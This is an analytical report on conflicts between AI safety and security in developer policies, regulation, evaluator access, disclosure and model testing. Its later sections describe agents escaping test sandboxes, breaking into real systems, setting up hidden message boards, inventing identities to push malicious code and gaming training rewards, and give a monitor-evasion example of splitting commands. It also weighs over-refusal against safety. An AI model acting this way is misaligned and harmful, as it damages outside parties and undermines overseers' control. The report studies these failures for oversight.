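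Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3 relies on a roadmap of safety goals and on regular risk reports, and it drops the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards are inadequate, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported. Anthropic sets the goals and decides when it has met them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one such goal, set in February, of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of reward programmes that covered its biological weapons filters.

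Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses security in an argument about safety. It assesses the danger that a model will pursue harmful aims of its own, and lists weight security, sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment) and review of the code the model writes among the measures that block it from acting on those aims. This is conditional dependency, but it does not imply that Anthropic checks whether weight security makes other safety work harder.

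The policy was still changing late in the year. The August report records new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times story, reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. The same month, the company's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back.

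The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical, for a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. These safeguards include both measures against misuse and security controls on the model.

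In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework after its model Astra had come close to the Critical level for cyberattack. New monitoring was adding about 20% to computing costs.

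OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a policy statement of 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to public release. At each stage the company judges "whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, and later relies more on the model's own training and on controls in the surrounding system. Safety and security measures are therefore judged together, and more of one can make up for less of another. This is closer to a joint requirement than two separate lists are, but the combined protections can be sufficient even when one measure is undermining another. OpenAI makes the judgement itself, with possible review by an internal advisory group and oversight by a committee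 of its foundation's board.

| Text | Safety duty | Security duty | Interaction duty | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Withstand errors and faults | Withstand unauthorised third parties | General: consider how all the requirements interact | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk (since August 2025) | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Adequate cybersecurity for model and infrastructure | None stated | European Commission |
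| EU Code of Practice (since 2025, voluntary) | Appropriate mitigations that resist attack | Security Goal and listed protections | Partial: weigh the security risk of evaluators' access; reassess after adding mitigations | AI Office, for signatories |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Publish and follow a plan to mitigate catastrophic risk | Cover protection of unreleased weights in the same plan | None stated | State Attorney General |
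| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | Similar to California | None stated | State authorities |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, 2026) | Safety goals and risk reports | Weight protection, as part of the case against misalignment risk | Recognises support between the two | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025, under revision in 2026) | Safeguards at High and Critical levels | Security controls at the same levels | Shared trigger; 2026 statement judges protections together | OpenAI |

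### Why a shared threshold does not resolve conflicts

A capability threshold is a shared trigger when reaching it requires both stronger safeguards and stronger protection of the model's weights. The Code requires signatories to set such triggers for the main systemic risks. They must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached, and their frameworks must describe "what safety and security mitigations Signatories would need to implement" at each tier. SB 53 also requires developers to define thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it lists the protection of weights as a separate subject, so developers can decide whether to link the two.

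It makes sense to link safety and security requirements because safeguards depend on protecting the model's weights from theft, and theft matters more the more dangerous the model is. A shared trigger for both requirements stops a developer from building elaborate filters around a model that it stores carelessly.

Antagonism is a different problem. The trigger has this form:

if capability ≥ threshold, then strengthen safeguards AND strengthen weight protection

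A developer satisfies the formula by doing both things, but the formula doesn't cover how a change to the weight protection affects the safeguards. A joint requirement would also have the developer estimate that effect before adopting the new protection and, if the safeguards would suffer, change the protection or add a measure to compensate.

An example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose that a model approaching a threshold each year has a 2% chance of causing serious harm through an undetected fault and a 4% chance of being stolen, and that both outcomes are equally bad. At the threshold, the safety team adds monitoring that should halve the chance of harm from a fault to 1%. The security team gives fewer people access to the weights, which reduces the chance of theft to 1%. Each team expects the total to fall from 6% to 2%. But the people who lost access include the researchers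 who investigate what the monitoring finds, and without them the chance of harm from a fault rises to 6%. The total therefore rises from 6% to 7%, although both teams did what the threshold required.

A shared trigger may even make such a mistake more likely, because two teams then change the same system at the same time, each relying on the other's old arrangements.

Under the Code, the developer in this example might discover the problem when it reassessed the model. With the risk at 7%, it would have to act if it had set its limit at 5%, but it could proceed if it had set the limit at 10%, even though letting the researchers back in under supervision might bring the risk close to 2%. The developer could therefore miss a conflict that made the risk higher than necessary but left it within the limit.

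Thresholds also miss conflicts that arise without a change in the model's capability. For example, a developer may tighten access after a break-in or add a log because of a customer's complaint. Not every threshold triggers both kinds of requirement, either. In version 2 of Anthropic's policy, a threshold for automating AI research required the stronger security standard but not the stronger deployment standard. Reaching it would have changed who could access the weights without prompting a review of the safeguards against misuse.

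## Conflicts over disclosure and outside access

The IAEA describes transparency as the general rule for nuclear safety, because operators who learn how an accident happened elsewhere can avoid repeating it. For security, the general rule is confidentiality, and operators share what they know with only a small group. An adversary who learns how a plant is protected can plan a better attack, and news of one malicious act may encourage others.

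The IAEA allows exceptions for general security information that an operator may need to release to keep the public adequately informed, and for safety information that the operator may need to withhold. For example, a probabilistic safety analysis estimates how combinations of failures could cause an accident, so it could also show a terrorist which equipment to destroy. If a safety incident reveals a security weakness, the operator may also have to limit who hears about the incident. The IAEA expects plant managers to sort the information under confidentiality rules that the state defines.

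AI developers face the same conflict, which can be put as an argument:

1. The more people know about a system and can examine it, the more of its faults they will find.
2. The more people know about a system and can reach it, the more chances an attacker has to learn its weaknesses or steal it.
3. Examiners and attackers need the same information and the same access.
4. Therefore, a rule that maximises openness harms security, and a rule that maximises secrecy harms safety.

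Even if all of this is true, a rule between the extremes may work well. Suppose, with invented figures, that each outside examiner independently has a 30% chance of finding a serious fault and a 1% chance of leaking something useful to an attacker.

| Examiners | Chance that someone finds the fault | Chance that someone leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 1 − 0.7⁶ = 0.88 | 1 − 0.99⁶ = 0.06 |
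| 60 | More than 0.99 | 1 − 0.99⁶⁰ = 0.45 |

The first six examiners provide most of the safety benefit with little risk of a leak. Another 54 would add little to safety and make a leak far more likely. Real examiners are not fully independent, and six colleagues with the same training may all miss the same fault. A developer may therefore gain more by inviting a few people from several organisations than many from one.

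Examiners and attackers don't always need the same things. Someone checking whether a model deceives its users has to question the model and read its training records, but doesn't need to take away a copy of the weights.

### Outside evaluators

Developers and evaluators agree that outside testing is useful but disagree over how much outsiders should see. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such testing as a way to confirm safety claims and guard against blind spots. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, says test results make it very hard to predict how a model will behave in other settings. Evaluators therefore also want to see training data and monitoring records and to talk to staff.

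For several years, outside evaluators had little special access to new AI models. According to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but then seemed to have no special access to new models for some time. In January 2026, Brundage (2026) found that outsiders still lacked reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims were accurate.

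Two exercises in 2026 suggest that developers miss vulnerabilities when they keep outsiders away. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents. Later, one employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. Outside access therefore helped security as well as safety, contrary to the simple argument above. However, nobody has determined how many faults go unnoticed because evaluators have too little access, or whether any of those faults has caused an accident.

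Evidence on the security cost of outside access is also thin. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys (a code that lets a program use a model) and later probed its public infrastructure. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that held unreleased models on its own computers would be a more attractive target. This is a reason to have evaluators work on the developer's premises, using its equipment, where the developer can control and record what they do.

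### The September 2026 commitments

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Giving evaluators more access cannot resolve this objection, because it is about their independence.

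On 15 October Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six work apart from the rest of METR, so even colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work. This separation keeps the group small without restricting what its members can examine.

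METR holds the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI systems, and with Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The blogger Zvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

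| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
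| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | One run; a second assessment awaits agreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models in internal use only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The insides of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

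OpenAI regards the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord, and says its procedures balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. Zvi welcomes the work but argues it falls well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

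On these terms, Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much closer to the September promises than anything OpenAI has agreed to. The arrangement is too recent to show whether employee-level access uncovers faults that narrower access misses. Anthropic compares it to regulators placing examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners.

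Developers also limit access for reasons other than security. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of revealing trade secrets. A company may have good reason to protect such secrets, but losing an advantage to a competitor is a different risk from helping someone steal or misuse a model. Rules on access should require developers to state which risk they are guarding against. Otherwise, a developer can present a commercial restriction as a security measure, and nobody can properly weigh the restriction against the harm it does to safety.

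### Published policies and redactions

A published safety policy lets outsiders compare a developer's promises with its conduct, but an attacker might also learn from a very detailed one what the developer's filters look for or who can access the weights. California's SB 53 requires publication but lets a developer make redactions necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

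New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, let developers make "appropriate redactions" to what they published, on grounds that included public safety, trade secrets and privacy. It also let the state's Attorney General see a fuller version on request. This is a sensible way to check whether a redaction was necessary, since the public would otherwise have to take the developer's word for it.

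Anthropic has tried a similar check with METR, which received the unredacted text of the company's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says it embeds evaluators because it cannot publish everything, as some details would help malicious actors and others are commercially sensitive. It gives the evaluators deep access, and they publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

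Checking a report's redactions does not reveal evidence that was never included in it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that this section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no specific redactions to assess. Yet the section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of faster research and a survey of how staff used the models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A developer that summarises its evidence instead of including it has nothing to redact, so it can withhold the same information without having to justify redactions.

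An evaluator's own publications can have similar gaps. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise with several companies, any of which could withdraw without METR announcing it. The public version leaves out some interesting supporting details without noting the omissions. METR depends on good relations with the companies and says this affected its decisions, including which redactions it challenged. It also sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims. This is some of the most direct evidence that restricted access can leave readers with a less complete account than the evaluator could have given, often without a way to tell where it is incomplete.

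### Incidents and vulnerabilities

Suppose an AI agent evades its developer's monitoring by splitting a forbidden command into several harmless-looking parts. Other developers need to know, because their monitoring may have the same weakness. But a detailed report would also teach the trick to anyone who wanted to misuse an agent. METR argues that developers should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure, because agents have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. A failure of those tools is therefore a security weakness that a developer has reason to keep confidential, even though other developers could learn from it.

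One solution is to give different readers different amounts of detail. In this example, the public could learn that the agent had evaded monitoring and what harm followed, while other developers and the regulator received the exact commands. California's SB 53 creates two such levels. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days (New York's deadline is 72 hours), or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the office will publish anonymised summaries each year.

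The California law counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A developer may therefore have no duty under this provision to report a theft before anyone has used the stolen model to cause harm, which is when a warning would be most useful.

Another solution is to delay publication. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software commonly tell its maker first and publish once the maker has fixed it or a set period, often 90 days, has passed. METR followed much the same order in August, when it published an account of the attacks on its own systems after responding to them. The right delay is harder to choose for AI models because the same trick may work on several companies' models. If one company publishes as soon as it has corrected its own model, it exposes the others.

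Outside investigators need more than a short incident report. In July 2026 METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate misbehaving agents, covering the questions to answer, the access required and how to share the findings. According to Tom's Guide, investigators would read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. METR and Redwood documented the July break-in at Hugging Face, and METR began investigating similar incidents at Anthropic. Zvi reports that METR had also asked to analyse OpenAI's internal incidents, but the first phase of the November agreement covers only the one training run. METR might find the causes of past incidents in that run's records, but only if those causes were also present in that run.

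### Staff and need-to-know rules

Security staff commonly share information only with people who need it for their work, whereas safety staff customarily share it widely. The IAEA describes need-to-know sharing as usual practice for security events. The rule works well for passwords, because the people who need them are easy to identify. It works less well for a suspected fault, because the employee who notices it may not know who could explain it, and that person may work outside the company.

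OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says that working with independent safety organisations remains a core part of its safety work. According to Zvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in.

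Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were justified without knowing what information the three shared. Balesni also says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their personal phones. He is an interested party, and no survey of OpenAI's staff confirms his account. Even a justified dismissal could discourage useful conversations if employees don't know exactly which rule their colleagues broke.

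Clear advance permission would reduce that uncertainty. Infobae reports that Anthropic's employees are allowed to share information with the embedded METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except in specified categories such as customer data. Checking a short list of exceptions is easier for an employee than deciding case by case whether an evaluator needs to know something. METR also proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would let employees describe concerns without their managers present.

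OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research is more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against publishing an employee's mistake, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of an accurate but embarrassing account. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

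SB 53 protects some disclosures regardless of company rules. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. The developer may not prevent such a report or punish the employee for making it. Outside evaluators are not on the list, so an employee who takes the same concern to METR cannot rely on this provision. Adding evaluators who work under binding confidentiality agreements would protect reports to them without allowing disclosure to just anyone.

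### Exchange between states

Governments have also found safety easier to discuss than security. Jeffrey Ding (2024), cited by Qi and colleagues, found that the United States could often share nuclear safety techniques with other countries more easily than nuclear security techniques, because sharing information about security could expose vulnerabilities in its own systems.

The difference was not absolute. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points to American cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. These are security devices in the sense used here, yet the United States had an interest in its rival keeping firm control of its weapons. China and the United States also jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026),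 a nuclear-risk nonprofit, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, but experts from the two countries met at the centre in July 2026 to continue the discussion.

Sharing safety techniques may be harder for AI than it was for nuclear power. RAND warns that by helping to make Chinese AI safer, the United States might also help China build more capable systems. It suggests that exchanging risk management procedures or incident reports may be safer than technical cooperation. However, an incident report that describes how an agent escaped its restrictions may reveal a weakness that the reporting country has not yet corrected. The IAEA's advice to nuclear regulators fits this case. It recommends that they exchange good practices and accident information across borders while protecting certain types of information.

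The terms of any such exchange would also need careful translation, since Chinese and Russian each use one word for both safety and security. Negotiators could avoid a misunderstanding by listing what each side will share, such as accident reports, and what it will withhold, such as how developers protect model weights.

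## Conflicts in training, testing and updating a model

Safety and security also conflict in a developer's own technical work, even if it shares nothing with outsiders. Training a model to resist attackers can make it worse at ordinary tasks. A model that refuses to help hackers also refuses to help the people who defend against them. Evaluators may have to switch off a model's safeguards to measure how dangerous it is. A repair that security staff want to make today may need weeks of safety testing first.

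### Resisting attacks at the cost of everyday accuracy

Some of the clearest evidence of this trade-off comes from image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. One defence, adversarial training, finds the small alteration to each training picture that causes the largest error, then trains the classifier on the altered pictures. Another, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the classifier's most common answer. Qi and colleagues report that both defences make classifiers harder to attack but less accurate on unaltered pictures.

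Suppose a classifier can tell cats from dogs in two ways (the figures here are invented). Ear shape gives the right answer for 90% of pictures. Thousands of faint patterns in the fur together give it for 99%, but an attacker can reverse them with changes too small to see. After normal training, the classifier relies on the fur. Adversarial training makes it rely on the ears instead, because the fur is misleading in the altered pictures, so it is right 90% of the time whether or not anyone attacks. If attackers supply a share a of the pictures, the normally trained classifier is right 0.99 × (1 − a) of the time, which is better than 90% until a reaches about 9%. Few classifiers face that many attacks. But where one successful attack could be disastrous, as with a scanner that looks for weapons in luggage, the overall share of right answers is the wrong basis for choosing between the two kinds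 of training.

Qi and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Moayeri and colleagues, which found a trade-off between resisting deliberate alterations and coping with natural differences between training pictures and new ones. This is a more serious problem for safety, because a self-driving car meets unfamiliar weather far more often than an attacker. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a broken defence can still help with common image corruptions. The effect seems to depend on the defence and the kind of natural change, so a developer has to measure it for each model.

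Language models can also fail by refusing harmless requests. A model that has learned to refuse every disguised request for a poison recipe may also refuse a parent who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, 100 of them disguised attempts to get dangerous help. Extra training raises the share of these attempts that it refuses from 50% to 95%, but also raises the share of harmless requests that it refuses from 0.1% to 1%. The training prevents 45 dangerous answers a day and causes about 9,000 more needless refusals, or 200 for each dangerous answer prevented. That is easy to justify if the answers would help someone make a biological weapon, but hard to justify if they would only be rude. Some of the people refused will also have needed the information to stay safe.

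Training can distort ordinary answers without causing refusals. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a reward meant to make a model, Mythos Preview, more honest. The model earned the reward by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. In February 2026, after seeing this and other signs that the model was gaming its training, Anthropic discarded three days of the run and changed the training tasks. No attacker was involved, but the mechanism is similar. Training that rewards one quality can push a model to overdo it in answers that don't need it.

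The best response is to put some of the protection outside the weights, where a developer can adjust it for each use without retraining the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a test of how often a model would try to compromise computer infrastructure during a cyber evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT service. This is the developer's own figure for one evaluation, and it doesn't show how many legitimate actions the same setup would prevent. Filters outside the weights also make mistakes, but a developer can set them strictly for the public and loosely for people with a good reason to need looser limits.

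### Refusing attackers and defenders alike

An attacker and a defender may send a model the same request, for example to find the weak points in a program and write code that exploits them. Anthropic's publicly released models have filters that block them from writing malware and offensive exploits. These filters would also block a company that wanted such code to test its own network.

OpenAI (2026) argues that models with advanced cyber skills need to help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its agents' break-in at Hugging Face lends it some support. Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion and, before OpenAI contacted them, had begun to contain it and reconstruct what had happened, using their own open-source models. They did not have to wait for another company's permission to use a capable tool. OpenAI later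 gave Hugging Face's staff access to its models through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme so that they could improve their defences.

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after concluding that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company plans to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards for some users through a programme called Daybreak.

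Tiered access means judging the person instead of the request, which helps when the request doesn't show intent. But approved users can misuse their access or have their accounts stolen. Vetting also favours large organisations that can prove who they are. Much widely used software depends on individual maintainers, who may have no employer to vouch for them and who need to find flaws before attackers do. If a developer relaxes the vetting to admit them, it will probably admit a few more attackers too.

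A trusted user also needs somewhere secure to run the model. Anthropic gives some partners access to Claude Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, and in August 2026 it was preparing security practices for them. Without these practices, the risk would shift from a partner's requests to the security of its computers.

The argument for generous access is weaker in biology. When a defender fixes a software flaw, attackers can no longer exploit it, so helping defenders first can make everyone safer. A laboratory that learns how a pathogen could spread more easily can't remove the danger with an update, and a vaccine may take months or years to reach people. How freely a developer should share dangerous knowledge therefore depends partly on how fast defenders can act on it.

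### Testing a model with its safeguards off

If a model refuses to attempt a serious cyberattack during testing, its low score doesn't show whether it has the skill to carry one out. Evaluators therefore often switch off the cyber filters and reduce the model's trained refusals. This serves safety, because the developer uses the result to decide which safeguards the released model needs. But it also means that a capable model is attacking computers without its usual protections, and only the sandbox keeps the attacks away from real systems.

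In July 2026 three organisations found that this arrangement had failed. OpenAI disclosed the first case on 21 July. Its agents had been taking ExploitGym, a very difficult test of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's August account, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any of its models. The agents, most of them running on an internal research model, got out of the sandbox through previously unknown flaws. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data.

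Much of this effort was unnecessary even for the agents' own purposes, because most already had an answer that OpenAI's marking program would have accepted. They continued because they wrongly expected a stricter check. Tasks that looked impossible also contributed, as 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board they had set up came from the 198 that no model had solved.

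OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring with hindsight. Staff had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July did not realise how significant these signs were. As Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so readers depend mainly on OpenAI's own account of the earlier period.

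OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, describes the company's review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. All six runs took place in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In one incident, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems.

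In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, in a set of runs that its first review had missed. The incident dated from January 2026 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress had already objected, in a letter to Anthropic, that the earliest incident then known went undetected for roughly three months.

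The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its own case on 28 July, when a security alert showed data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These are not reliable rates for each model because the runs influenced one another. Later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm.

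| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access during the tests | Blocked, but agents got round the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Safeguards removed | Some trained refusals, and the filters used in public products | Filters and monitoring against misuse | Developers' cyber filters |
| What failed in the arrangements | Existing monitors did not cover the tests, and early warnings did not reach the right people | The tests relied on a single layer of protection that nobody had checked properly | No monitor watched the tests as they ran, and AISI had not updated its view of the risk |
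| How the organisation found out | Security alert on 19 July, after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion | Review that began on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure | Security alert on 28 July |

These were failures of both safety and security. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It changed its view in September, after a fuller analysis found that the models tended to explain away strong evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. Even the research model that had stopped by itself in the original incident usually continued in reruns.

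Isolation and cyber filters could each have prevented harm where the other was missing. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment, and it found that the cyber filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three main ones. But one of its newer monitors, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's incorrect claim that the environment was simulated.

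### Stopping the tests

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious runs. Internal and external tests had both resumed by 31 August, under new rules. Halting this safety work on security grounds was reasonable, because the tests were endangering other people's systems. But while outside evaluators can't test a new model, the developer has less evidence about what the model can do. If the developer keeps training or releasing models in the meantime, it may build up a risk that nobody is measuring. Stopping the tests is much easier to defend if the releases that depend on them are also delayed.

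Both companies also slowed some of their training. Anthropic stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (training tasks) to train unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold when the company published its account on 26 August.

Monitoring is harder to add to training than to testing. During a test, a monitor can block a forbidden action and end the run, but during training the model may be rewarded for getting around the block, which would teach it to evade oversight. Anthropic modified its monitor to avoid this before using it in training. It also tries not to train models on their written reasoning, since they might learn to hide what they are doing. In spring 2026, it found that it had accidentally trained on this reasoning in a fraction of its runs.

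Most of the new rules for testing protect other people's systems without making the results less informative. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to use a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default and to check it before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. A monitor should watch the run and end it if the model goes beyond the agreed targets. Evaluators should also confirm that each task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for a solution elsewhere. AISI found the same problem in its own tests, where faulty instructions in some runs implied that only a forbidden route would work. However, some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to succeed without doing so.

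Anthropic's rules also require the instructions to state which systems the model may attack. Although this is sensible, it means evaluators can learn how skilled the model is but not whether it would respect an unstated limit. A company that deploys agents needs to know both, because its staff will sometimes forget to state a limit. Evaluators may therefore need a separate test of the model's conduct, with vaguer instructions and even stricter isolation.

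Isolating a test makes it safer but also less realistic. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation to compare its models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But in every case where the newer models did so, they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave well on the real internet, or they might make the same mistake as Mythos 5, and the experiment can't settle which because it was isolated.

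### Patching at once or testing first

In *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, Menon and Vidalis list areas where safety and security practices are likely to conflict, from a system's first requirements to its operation and maintenance. The list is for engineers of any safety-critical system, and a given system may not have every conflict listed.

Safety and security requirements can conflict when a system needs updating. Safety engineers must check any change to a critical system, including a patch, as thoroughly as the system's importance demands, but security engineers routinely patch quickly because attackers soon learn about known flaws. The same conflict affects the tools used to build the system. Safety practice is to change them as little as possible during development, but if an attacker knows that a developer won't update its tools for two years, the attacker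 has that long to exploit them.

Retesting is especially difficult for a language model. When engineers change one part of an ordinary program, they can often show that the other parts don't depend on it. But further training to correct one fault in a model changes parameters that also affect its other behaviour. An update that blocks a new jailbreak might therefore make the model worse at reading medical notes, and a developer who tested only the jailbreak couldn't rule this out.

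Whether to test a security patch before deploying it depends on how likely an attack is during testing. Suppose that testing takes ten days and reduces the chance of the patch causing a serious fault from 5% to 1%, and that a successful attack would be as bad as a serious fault. If attackers have a 2% chance of exploiting the flaw each day, the chance that they succeed during testing is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, so patching at once is clearly better. If the daily chance is only 0.1%, the risk from attacks is about 1%. Testing first is then better, because the total risk is about 2%, compared with 5% for patching at once. The two options are about equal at a daily chance of 0.4%.

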